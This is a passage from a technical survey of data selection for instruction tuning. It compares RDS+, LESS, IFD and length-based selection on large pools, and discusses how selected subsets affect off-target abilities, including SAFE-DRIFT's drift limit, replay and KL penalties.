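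*Long Is More for Alignment* addresses the concern that judges favour longer answers. The model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples wrote answers about as long as those of the LIMA-trained model, and judges still preferred them. That is a fair defence of the win over LIMA, but not of the wins over full Alpaca and AlpaGasus, whose models wrote shorter answers. In Diddee and Ippolito's tests, which used length-controlled win rates, selecting the longest responses did not consistently beat random selection.

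Cui and colleagues ran a more direct test with Qwen3 4B. They drew examples at random, without scoring their quality, but set quotas that favoured longer conversations. These quotas alone raised the judged average to 38.2, compared with 34.7 for ordinary random selection and 36.5 for IFD. The checkable average fell from 76.4 to 75.1, a difference of roughly the same size as the variation between runs.

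However, length did not explain all of the gains over random selection. When the random subset had the same length quotas, selecting by a quality score still beat it by 1.6 points on the judged tests and 1.4 on the checkable ones, and Cui and colleagues' full method beat it by 1.9 and 2.6. Cui and colleagues were testing their own method, but the matched quotas make the comparison fairer than most.

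Selecting long responses can also help on tests that involve no judge. Xia, Yu and colleagues grouped each pool into clusters and selected by length within them. With Llama 3, this beat every random draw on both pools, and on WildChat it also beat the full pool. Qwen2 showed no clear gain, which fits their explanation that weaker base models benefit more from training on long texts. The amount of training text may also contribute, since all the subsets had 10,000 examples and the one with the longest responses therefore contained more text. The experiment did not include a random subset with the same number of tokens. With 50,000 examples from OpenHermes, one random draw scored slightly higher than length selection with Llama 3 (55.6 against 55.4).

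## Selection from pools of millions of examples

Most selection experiments use pools much smaller than the datasets used to train popular models. To test selection at a realistic scale, Ivison and colleagues went back to the sources of two open instruction datasets, Tulu V2 and Tulu 3. Those datasets contain only a sample of each source, but they kept everything except exact duplicates, which gave them pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples.

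A single source makes up more than half of each pool. In the Tulu V2 pool, that source is Open Orca, a set of GPT answers to older language-processing tasks, which makes up 71% of the pool. Open Orca and FLAN together make up 94%, and conversations, code and everything else make up the remaining 6%. In the Tulu 3 pool, the largest source is a collection of machine-written mathematics problems.

The main experiments trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B for two epochs and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, TydiQA, HumanEval, SQuAD and AlpacaEval. The target sets ranged from 8 examples for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD.

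### How RDS+ works

The most successful method, RDS+, selects examples that a language model represents in a similar way to the target examples. The model, normally the one to be trained, reads each example's instruction and response. For every token, its last layer produces a vector called a hidden state. RDS+ combines these into one vector for the whole example, giving later tokens more weight:

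$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$ and $L$ is the number of tokens. In a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state reflects only its own token and the ones before it, so only the last reflects the entire text.

RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate's vector and each target example's vector, and builds the subset by round-robin selection. With 8 target examples and a budget of 10,000, each target example gets 1,250 turns.

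When one subset has to serve several tasks, each candidate's score for a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's target examples, and the method adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate for each task in turn. Ivison and colleagues also tried averaging each candidate's scores across tasks, but the average result fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Candidates were generally more similar to GSM8K examples than to AlpacaEval examples, so mathematics probably dominated the averaged scores.

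### From 200,000 examples to 5.8 million

The first experiment selected 10,000 examples from either the whole Tulu V2 pool or a sample of 200,000. The targeted methods made a separate selection for each task. The scores below are averages over the seven tasks. GTR and NV are off-the-shelf text encoders used in place of hidden states in the similarity calculation.

| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
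|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| Text encoder (NV) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Text encoder (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Random, uniform | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the full pool because it would have needed gradients for all 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints. By their formula, that would take about 870 times as much compute as training on the 10,000 selected examples.

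RDS+ led in both columns, but its lead over LESS on the smaller pool depends heavily on HumanEval, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6, lower than random selection. Without HumanEval, the gap between their averages shrinks from 2.2 points to about half a point. HumanEval has only 148 problems, and each selection method had a single training run, so the lead is weak evidence that RDS+ chooses better data than LESS.

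### Why hidden states did better than in the LESS experiments

The success of RDS+ is surprising because Xia and colleagues had found that RDS, the simpler last-token version, did worse than random selection by 1.5 points on MMLU, 2.2 on BBH and 5.9 on TydiQA. Their version also kept the highest-scoring candidates instead of selecting round-robin.

The weighted average explains only a small part of the difference. Ivison and colleagues tested several versions of the vector on the 200,000-example pool:

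| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of all tokens (RDS+) | 46.4 |
| Plain average of all tokens | 45.8 |
| Last token only | 45.4 |
| Response only | 45.1 |
| Instruction only | 43.2 |

Even the last-token version beat LESS and both kinds of random selection here. Something else must therefore be the main reason for the reversal, perhaps round-robin selection, the more varied pool, or training all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Ivison and colleagues did not test these separately.

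The apparent conflict between the two papers also comes partly from their choice of tasks. Xia and colleagues compared RDS with LESS only on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA. In Ivison and colleagues' results, LESS still averages higher on those three tasks, with 48.7 against 47.3 for RDS+ and 46.7 for uniform random selection. RDS+ did much better than LESS on tasks missing from the earlier comparison, especially HumanEval and AlpacaEval.

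In a later comparison by Nayak and colleagues on the same 200,000-example pool, LESS also did better on three of five tasks. *ICLHerd* (2026), which proposes another selection method, reports that hidden-state similarity and random selection are both strong baselines. RDS+ seems to be about as accurate as LESS overall, but it needs only a forward pass over the pool, which is why Ivison and colleagues could run it on millions of examples.

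### Why a larger pool can make selection worse

Selecting 10,000 examples means taking the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.17% of the larger one. Selection from the larger pool is therefore much stricter, and the result depends on what kind of example gets the most extreme scores. It can be worse than the result from the smaller pool, even though the larger pool contains every example in the smaller one.

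Suppose one example in every thousand is garbled text with extremely high perplexity. The smaller pool contains 200 such examples, so selecting by highest perplexity fills 2% of the subset with them. The larger pool contains 5,800, which fill 58%. A larger pool also helps a method whose top scores mark useful examples. If one example in a thousand closely resembles a GSM8K problem, the larger pool contains 5,800 good matches instead of 200.

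The results for RDS+ fit this account. With the larger pool, its score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 on GSM8K and from 42.3 to 53.5 on AlpacaEval, but by less than three points on each of the other tasks. The smaller pool probably had too few good examples for GSM8K and AlpacaEval but enough for the rest.

However, similarity to the target does not guarantee an improvement. The two text encoders' scores moved in opposite directions, mostly because of AlpacaEval, where GTR rose from 16.7 to 43.8 and NV fell from 24.0 to 10.9. The reason is unclear, since NV topped a leading ranking of text encoders when Ivison and colleagues ran the experiments.

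They conclude that four of the seven scoring methods they examined got worse with the larger pool. Two of those declines, 0.5 points for middle perplexity and 1.1 for NV, may be chance, because balanced random selection also lost 1.1 points even though its scores are averages of three runs. The declines for IFD (2.9) and highest perplexity (3.8) are more convincing.

### One subset for seven tasks

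Most instruction-tuned models have to handle many tasks, so Ivison and colleagues next selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. This set is the same size as the Tulu V2 dataset, which its developers had assembled by hand from the same sources.

| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TydiQA | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 25.7 |
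| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 45.1 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 49.1 | 39.4 | 10.5 | 21.6 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 41.2 | 21.8 | 27.7 |
| Text encoder (GTR) | 48.0 | 35.7 | 88.4 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| Tulu V2, assembled by hand | 49.5 | 54.4 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 22.7 | 33.1 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 35.2 | 35.1 |

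Only RDS+ and the GTR encoder beat balanced random selection. RDS+ also beat the hand-assembled dataset, but only because of GSM8K, where it was 12.5 points ahead. It was 8.8 points behind on AlpacaEval. RDS+ scored lower on MMLU than either random subset, although MMLU was one of its targets.

IFD had the highest AlpacaEval score in the table and by far the lowest SQuAD score. Its subset contained an unusually large share of ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, which fits IFD's tendency to score open-ended requests highly. Training on such conversations teaches a model to write the full, chatty answers that AlpacaEval's judge tends to rate highly. Ivison and colleagues used the first version of AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length.

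Full answers do badly on SQuAD because the benchmark scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference. If the reference is one word and the model puts it in a correct ten-word sentence, precision is 0.1 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 18 out of 100. In pilot runs, Ivison and colleagues noticed that models often gave correct but wordy answers, so they put three worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format. The model trained on IFD's selection may still have given wordy answers, in which case its score of 17.0 reflects its style more than its ability to read a passage.

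IFD's average was 11.8 points below that of balanced random selection. SQuAD accounts for 10.1 of those points, and TydiQA, which also requires short answers from a passage, accounts for most of the rest. On the other five benchmarks, both methods averaged 38.8, because IFD's lead on AlpacaEval offset its lower scores on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval. IFD's subset therefore suited one kind of use at the expense of others, rather than being uniformly bad.

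### Target examples unrelated to the tests

RDS+ had an advantage over general-purpose methods in these experiments because its target examples came from the test benchmarks. Someone building a general assistant can't know every task in advance, so Ivison and colleagues repeated the selection of 326,000 examples with target examples from two other sources, WildChat (the collection of real conversations with ChatGPT) and Arena Hard (a benchmark of difficult user requests).

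The average was 47.8 with WildChat targets, barely above balanced random selection. It rose to 50.4 with Arena Hard targets, close to the 50.9 for task-specific targets. Ivison and colleagues conclude that data selected using a high-quality target set can generalise well to unseen tasks.

That conclusion is too strong. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard both consist of open-ended requests, so AlpacaEval is hardly an unseen kind of task for a model trained on data chosen to match Arena Hard. The Arena Hard selection scored 59.4 on AlpacaEval, nearly 14 points more than the task-specific selection. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 48.9, compared with 51.8 for the task-specific selection and 48.2 for balanced random selection.

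The approach failed on the second pool, Tulu 3. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from it, as many as the official Tulu 3 dataset contains, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them.

| Training data | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TydiQA | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 74.6 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| Random, balanced | 74.7 | 72.4 | 87.4 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
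| Official Tulu 3 dataset | 73.3 | 71.9 | 85.5 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| RDS+, task-specific targets | 76.1 | 80.2 | 90.2 | 72.1 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 77.6 | 83.8 |
| RDS+, Arena Hard targets | 67.3 | 84.5 | 66.3 | 49.4 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 78.7 | 75.7 |

With Arena Hard targets, the average was more than seven points lower than with random data. The model did best of all on AlpacaEval, but scored over 20 points lower on both TydiQA and SQuAD than with task-specific targets. IFD showed a similar pattern on the first pool, and wordy answers may again be part of the cause. A target set of difficult requests evidently does not represent every other task, and how much it misses depends on the pool.

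Task-specific RDS+ still came first on the Tulu 3 pool, but it led balanced random selection by only 1.4 points, 1.1 of which came from AlpacaEval. Only the random baselines were run more than once, so a lead of this size could be partly luck. Both random subsets also beat the official dataset, which suggests that careful manual mixing is not an especially strong baseline on these seven tests.

### When RDS+ repays its compute

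Ivison and colleagues selected subsets of up to 2.5 million examples from the Tulu V2 pool, and RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every size they tried. Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, gave an average score within 0.1 points of training on the full pool. Training on more than a million chosen this way gave better results than the full pool.

Those comparisons leave out the compute for scoring. Ivison and colleagues count $4N$ operations per token for scoring with a model of $N$ parameters, and $12N$ for two epochs of training. On that count, scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much compute as training on a random subset of 1.9 million. If only 10,000 examples are then selected for training, more than 99% of the total compute goes to scoring.

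RDS+ becomes a better use of compute than random selection when it selects roughly 326,000 examples. Scoring the pool and training on that subset takes as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random examples, or 39% of the compute needed to train on the full pool. This threshold applies only to this pool, because larger pools take longer to score, regardless of how many examples are selected.

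The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because $4N$ allows for two forward passes over the pool and RDS+ needs only one. The running times also look better than the formula predicts. Scoring the Tulu 3 pool took 87 H100 GPU-hours, while training on 2.5 million examples took 496. The vectors can also be reused for new target tasks.

A smaller scoring model would save more compute. Ivison and colleagues used eight models to select from a balanced pool of 100,000 examples, then trained eight models on each selection. Models trained on data selected with Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B, the best selector. The two 70-billion-parameter selectors scored 62.4 and 62.5, so their larger size brought no benefit over Llama 2 7B.

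Ivison and colleagues infer that the scoring model need not match the model to be trained. Qwen 2.5 was the one clear exception, scoring 56.5 when trained on the selection made by Qwen 2.5 1.5B and at most 53.7 with any other. The choice of scoring model can also matter for no obvious reason, as selections made by Llama 2 13B gave the lowest average of all (60.5) even though it is closely related to the best scoring model.

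### How recent open models chose their instruction data

Developers of recent open models mostly describe choosing and mixing whole sources and filtering out bad examples, rather than ranking a pool by a score. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually detailed. Its account of the instruction data doesn't mention scoring by RDS+, influence or IFD, although four of the five researchers behind RDS+ are affiliated with the institute.

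The Olmo team collected prompts from existing datasets and generated many of the responses with other models. They removed incomplete or repetitive answers, code that failed its tests, and responses that broke a checkable requirement. They also cut back irrelevant topics, such as requests for images. To choose the mixture, they trained a model on a base set of 100,000 examples, then trained others, each on the base set plus up to 100,000 examples from one category.

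These trials showed trade-offs between benchmarks. For the reasoning model, adding examples with precise, checkable instructions raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered HumanEval from 35.4 to 25.0. For the ordinary chat model, adding mathematics raised GSM8K from 30.1 to 39.7 but lowered BBH from 29.5 to 23.9. Nearly every source helped on at least one test, so the team included some examples from each. The final datasets have between 2.1 and 2.3 million examples.

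The trials are a coarse kind of selection. Adding a category increased the amount of training data as well as changing its content, and the team reports no run that added the same number of randomly drawn examples, a control that selection papers usually include. But each trial measures a source's effect on real benchmarks, whereas influence and IFD only predict an example's value.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 314 billion parameters. Its instruction data came mainly from selected datasets in Nemotron, a family released by NVIDIA, along with other collected and machine-written examples. The developers trained a preliminary model and looked for the decisions that led it to fail at tasks involving tools. They then generated similar situations with corrected actions, instead of searching a pool for them, and added these to the data. They trained the final model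 from the pretrained version.

Motif Technologies did score individual examples by difficulty at a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The model attempted each prompt four to eight times, and the developers discarded prompts it never solved or solved too consistently. Like IFD, this filter is meant to keep examples the model can still learn from, but it directly measures whether the model succeeds at the task.

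*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does describe targeted selection from a pool. The developers had a partly trained model answer a set of questions, and a judge model compared the answers with references. For each failure, they obtained a description of the missing skill and of training data that might teach it. For mathematics and code, they used these descriptions as search queries, retrieved the nearest examples in the pool by embedding similarity, and gave each query a weighted share of the total number of examples to select. The final phase of instruction tuning used 512,000 examples. The retrieval step closely resembles the similarity methods that did best in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, but its targets come from the model's mistakes instead of a benchmark's sample questions.

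## Effects on tasks outside the target

A subset that suits its target can train a model that does badly on other tasks. Ivison and colleagues found this on reading tests when they used Arena Hard as the target. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFE-DRIFT* that researchers typically test a selected subset only on its target task. Many selection experiments therefore could not reveal such a weakness.

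### How a subset changes other abilities

A subset can lower off-target performance by leaving skills out. If the full pool would have taught a model some translation and the subset contains none, the model misses that improvement but may keep the ability it already had. This may be why the MMLU scores fell under IFD selection and recovered with larger subsets. The skills left out depend on the selection method. In tests by Han and Huang, IFD produced better models than DEITA on AlpacaEval but worse ones on BBH.

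Training can also damage abilities the model already has, because many tasks depend on the same parameters. The one-step formula behind LESS works for any loss, so it also predicts effects on other tasks. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe forgetting. If the gradients of a training example and of another task have a negative inner product, a step on the example raises the loss on that task. In the earlier example with two parameters, the target gradient was (3, 4), candidate A had (6, 0) and candidate B had (0.6, 0.8). Suppose another task has the gradient (−1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the target loss by 0.18 but raises the other task's loss by 0.06. A step on B lowers both, by 0.05 and 0.01. A method that scores examples only by their effect on the target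 does not account for this difference.

Finally, a model can keep its knowledge but stop answering in the form that a test requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, tuned Qwen1.5 7B Chat on Chinese questions and answers about medicine, law or finance, and tested it on C-Eval, a set of four-option Chinese exam questions. Before tuning, the model followed the instruction to choose a single option 87% of the time and answered 65% of the questions correctly. After tuning on 20,000 medical examples, these figures fell to 23% and 11%. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so forgotten facts alone can't explain the 11%, and the model must often have failed to name an option.

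Jung and colleagues guard against this problem by scoring MMLU both from the answer the model writes and from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. The probabilities depend less on the format the model has learned.

### Separating choice from size

Training on fewer examples takes fewer steps, which usually changes a model less. In *DAiSy* (2026), a study of data selection for pretraining, models with 720 million parameters improved steadily on IFEval over five epochs of instruction tuning, while their predictions of ordinary web text became worse. A small subset may therefore preserve other abilities just because it is small, so tests outside the target, like tests on it, need a comparison with a random subset of the same size.

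Zhang, Tian and colleagues included one when they tuned two models on medical, legal and financial data. In the table, "domain" is the average score on tests of those three subjects, and "general" is the average of GSM8K, MMLU and ARC.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: domain | General | Qwen3 8B: domain | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 61.6 | 53.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Random 10% | 47.9 | 59.0 | 51.9 | 69.1 |
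| LESS 10% | 55.3 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 64.6 |
| Orthogonal Gradient Selection 10% | 57.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

Training on small random subsets instead of the full pool raised general-ability scores by 5.9 points with Llama and 8.8 with Qwen. Subsets of the same size chosen with LESS raised them by only 2.5 and 4.3 points. The improvement over the full pool therefore comes from the smaller size, and choosing examples with LESS rather than at random lowered scores by 3.4 and 4.5 points.

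Orthogonal Gradient Selection, Zhang, Tian and colleagues' own method, did better than LESS on both measures. It averages the gradients of 300 to 500 general examples, then scores domain examples by $1 - |\cos|$, which favours those whose gradients are nearly at right angles to that average. A small model from the same family computes the gradients, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning selects the cluster to draw examples from at each step. The absolute value is an odd choice, because candidates with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 score the same, although the first would help general tasks and the second would harm them.

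Unlike the other methods in the table, this method also mixes general examples into the training. Without them, Qwen3 8B still averaged 71.2 on the general tests and 59.5 on the domain tests, so most of the method's advantage over LESS seems to come from the choice of domain examples. However, some of the protected examples come from GSM8K and MMLU, which are also two of the three general tests. The study does not report the untuned models' scores, so it is unclear whether any of these subsets preserved the models' original abilities.

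Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the full dataset with a random half and a half that their method, GrADS, selected. GrADS measures the size of each example's gradient and keeps those with the most typical values, leaving out examples that look trivial or confusing. Before tuning, the model scored 65.2 on C-Eval and 55.5 on GSM8K. Afterwards its scores were:

| Tuned on | C-Eval: full | Random half | Selected half | GSM8K: full | Random half | Selected half |
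|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 11.3 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Law | 24.2 | 30.3 | 31.2 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Finance | 10.8 | 15.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The model trained on the selected half of the legal data scored 11 points higher on GSM8K than the one trained on the full dataset, but so did the model trained on a random half. With the financial data, the choice of examples accounted for about two thirds of the gain on C-Eval. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the forgetting as "substantially mitigated", which is true compared with training on the full dataset, but every tuned model performed much worse than the untuned model.

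A test of reasoning in a low-resource language shows that results can mislead when there is no random subset for comparison. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) selected the 15,607 best-structured examples from 62,562 and predicted that they would beat a random selection by more than two points. The selected subset averaged 69.5, a random subset 69.0 and the full dataset 69.5. The researchers' earlier results had seemed to show that smaller datasets were better, but those subsets came from different collections. *LAMDAS* (2025) reports an effect of size in a related kind of training, continued pretraining on code. A random subset outperformed the full dataset, probably because less training on pure code preserved more of the model's ability to follow written instructions.

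### A limit on drift

SAFE-DRIFT builds protection for other abilities into the selection itself. Besides the pool and the target set, it needs a reference set of prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Jung and colleagues define drift as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers of the base model and those of the tuned model on these prompts:

$$D(\Delta\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

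KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the base model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.02, and changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.51. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and cannot be negative, so the approximation has no first-order term and starts with the square of the update.

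The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. To estimate it, the method samples answers to the reference prompts from the base model and computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability. The method penalises parameter changes more heavily in directions where these gradients are large, because a small step there changes the answers a lot.

The best update is the one that lowers the target loss most without exceeding a drift limit $\rho$ or a length limit $\epsilon$. When both limits restrict the update, it is

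$$\Delta\theta^{\star} \propto -(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the target gradient and the two limits together determine $\alpha$. This is called a damped natural gradient. It shrinks the expensive directions most, and the damping term $\alpha$ keeps the cheap ones from growing without bound. With no drift limit, the best update points along $-g$, the direction that LESS looks for. On this view, LESS is the special case in which any amount of drift is acceptable.

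### An example with two directions

Suppose that a step in one direction of the parameter space causes 25 times as much drift as an equal step in another, so that $F$ has the entries 25 and 1 on its diagonal, and that the target loss falls equally fast in both directions. Without a drift limit, the best update moves equally in each direction, for example by (0.1, 0.1). This lowers the target loss by about 0.20 and causes a drift of ½ × (25 × 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.13.

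With $\alpha = 1$, the formula divides the first entry by 26 and the second by 2. Scaled to the same length, the update is then (0.011, 0.141), which lowers the target loss by 0.152 and causes a drift of 0.011. The improvement is about a quarter smaller than without the division, and the drift is over 90% smaller.

Changing the direction of the step helps only because the target can improve in the low-drift direction. If the target loss depended only on the high-drift direction, the only way to limit drift would be to take a shorter step, and keeping the drift at 0.011 would mean giving up nearly 80% of the improvement. If the target loss depended only on the low-drift direction, a full-length step would already be within the limit. Jung and colleagues call the overlap between the target and the high-drift directions entanglement.

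SAFE-DRIFT then looks for a subset whose average update is close to the ideal one. It adds examples one at a time, taking account of those already in the subset. Suppose movement in the first of two directions is heavily penalised, and one example pushes the parameters by (0.1, 0.1) while another pushes them by (−0.1, 0.1). Each would be penalised alone, but together they cancel out in the first direction, so the method can use both. To limit computation, it uses LoRA gradients in at most 640 directions, chosen from those that matter most for the reference prompts, the pool and the target.

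The drift limit applies to the ideal update. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the selected subset may exceed it, and that a calculation for one small step may not hold over a full training run.

### Four experiments with SAFE-DRIFT

All four main experiments used a version of OLMo 2 7B, one epoch of LoRA training and three random seeds:

- For programming, the methods selected 15% of 20,000 CodeAlpaca examples, with HumanEval as the target. The protected behaviour was the StereoSet score, the share of prompts on which the model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than its opposite.
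- For medicine, they selected 25% of 2,000 MedMCQA questions, with MedQA as the target. The protected tests were TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias.
- For emotional support, they selected 10% of 5,000 conversations, with another set of conversations, ESConv, as the target and GSM8K as the protected test.
- For instruction following, they selected 5% of 100,000 FLAN examples, with IFEval as the target and MMLU as the protected test.

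The table shows the change in points from the base model, with standard deviations. DSIR selects examples whose word sequences resemble the target's, and Prismatic favours examples with rare kinds of gradient. The version of LESS used here is simplified and takes gradients from the base model instead of four checkpoints.

| Experiment and test | Random | LESS | DSIR | Prismatic | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
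| Programming: HumanEval (target) | 13.6 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 0.3 | 12.2 ± 1.5 | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 13.2 ± 0.4 |
| Programming: StereoSet | 0.5 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 0.1 ± 0.7 |
| Medicine: MedQA (target) | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 1.6 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Medicine: TruthfulQA | −6.9 ± 2.3 | −6.2 ± 0.5 | −8.3 ± 1.9 | −8.0 ± 2.2 | −3.8 ± 1.0 |
| Medicine: BBQ | −2.6 ± 3.6 | 1.4 ± 4.2 | −0.4 ± 1.1 | −7.1 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 3.3 |
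| Support: ESConv (target) | 4.7 ± 8.0 | 5.3 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 0.8 | 3.9 ± 0.6 |
| Support: GSM8K | 6.4 ± 0.7 | 7.2 ± 0.8 | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 6.9 ± 1.5 | 8.4 ± 0.4 |
| Support: MMLU | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.9 ± 0.4 | 2.5 ± 0.8 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 1.0 |
| Instructions: IFEval (target) | 3.5 ± 2.4 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 2.1 |
| Instructions: MMLU | −0.8 ± 1.4 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | −0.7 ± 0.9 | −0.5 ± 2.8 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |

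SAFE-DRIFT scored best on StereoSet, where closer to zero is better, but the deviations are as large as the differences between methods. Random selection did best on the programming target and came second on StereoSet.

The trade-off is clearest in the medical experiment, where every method lowered TruthfulQA scores. SAFE-DRIFT lowered them least but also gained least on MedQA. It lost about 2.5 TruthfulQA points for every MedQA point gained, compared with 2.1 for random selection and 3.0 for LESS. SAFE-DRIFT may therefore have protected TruthfulQA scores partly by teaching the model less medicine. Its examples were also shorter. By the study's compute estimates, the model trained on about half as much text as it did with random selection, from the same number of examples.

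In the emotional support experiment, every method improved scores on GSM8K and MMLU, so there was no decline on these benchmarks to prevent. Jung and colleagues suggest that emotional support draws on the same general knowledge and reasoning as the benchmarks. A change in answer format could also have raised the scores.

On the instruction-following task, the MMLU score did not change under LESS but fell 0.8 points under random selection. The MMLU test used here had only 200 questions, so the drop amounts to fewer than two questions, well within the variation between runs.

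LESS did better than random selection on five of the six off-target rows in this table, though mostly by small margins, and clearly worse outside the target in the experiments of Zhang, Tian and colleagues. The results may differ because a subset that changes the model more on its target also changes it more elsewhere. In those experiments, LESS gained over seven points more than random selection on the domain tests, while here it gained less than random selection on three of the four targets.

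### Predicted and measured drift

When Jung and colleagues varied the drift limit, the predicted drift tracked the measured KL divergence, with rank correlations of 0.97 for medicine and 0.67 for emotional support. The prediction is less useful for comparing methods. In a programming test with OLMo 2 7B, SAFE-DRIFT's predicted drift was less than a tenth of that for random selection, but its measured divergence was higher, at 0.0127 compared with 0.0106 for random selection and 0.0098 for LESS.

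When the programming experiment was repeated with five base models, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the measured divergence by 31% to 60% compared with training on the full pool. Random subsets of equal size reduced it by 20% to 66%, so the subsets' smaller size could account for most of the benefit.

KL divergence also counts improvements as drift. In one comparison on emotional support, SAFE-DRIFT had the highest divergence of the four methods tested, even though it produced the largest gains on GSM8K and MMLU. A limit on drift is therefore better suited to behaviour that should not change, such as refusals, than to skills that might improve.

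### Knowing what to protect

SAFE-DRIFT can protect only what the reference set represents, so its users have to know in advance what the model might lose. Jung and colleagues warn that a reference set with gaps will underestimate the true drift. Orthogonal Gradient Selection has the same requirement, since its general examples have to represent every ability worth keeping.

Including a benchmark in the reference set does not ensure that performance on it is preserved. Jung and colleagues reran the medical experiment with different combinations of BBQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU in the reference set. With SAFE-DRIFT, TruthfulQA scores fell by 9.8 to 10.5 points when the set included TruthfulQA and by 9.3 when it did not, compared with 10.7 under random selection. BBQ scores rose by 3.8 to 8.5 points whether or not the set included BBQ, but fell by 4.9 under random selection. MedQA gains were much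 larger in this rerun than in the main experiment, at 7.8 to 9.4 points compared with 1.5, so results for this task evidently vary a great deal with the details of the training.

### Replay and KL penalties

Replay, an older remedy for forgetting, mixes examples of abilities the model should keep into the new training data. These examples can make up most of the mixture, as in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), where 17% of the data is medical and the rest is general. Replay alone does not improve the choice of domain data. When Zhang, Tian and colleagues kept replay but dropped their orthogonality rule, Qwen3 8B averaged 71.8 on the general tests but only 52.0 on the domain tests, the same as with random selection.

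Jung and colleagues found replay much less effective. In their programming experiment, they replaced 10% of the LESS subset with StereoSet sentences. The gain on HumanEval fell from 11.6 points to 2.2, and the model diverged more from the base model than it did without replay. Replacing 20% increased the divergence further. The choice of replay data probably explains these results. StereoSet's sentences are not the model's own answers, so training on them pulls the model away from its original behaviour. Replaying the base model's own answers would be a fairer test.

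A KL penalty acts during training instead. It adds the divergence from the base model on reference prompts to the loss, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly to discourage change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tuning}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

On the medical task, this worked better than SAFE-DRIFT:

| Method | MedQA (target) | Reference tests | Measured divergence |
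|---|---|---|---|
| LESS with penalty | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with penalty | 3.0 ± 1.6 | 0.9 ± 2.1 | 1.53 |
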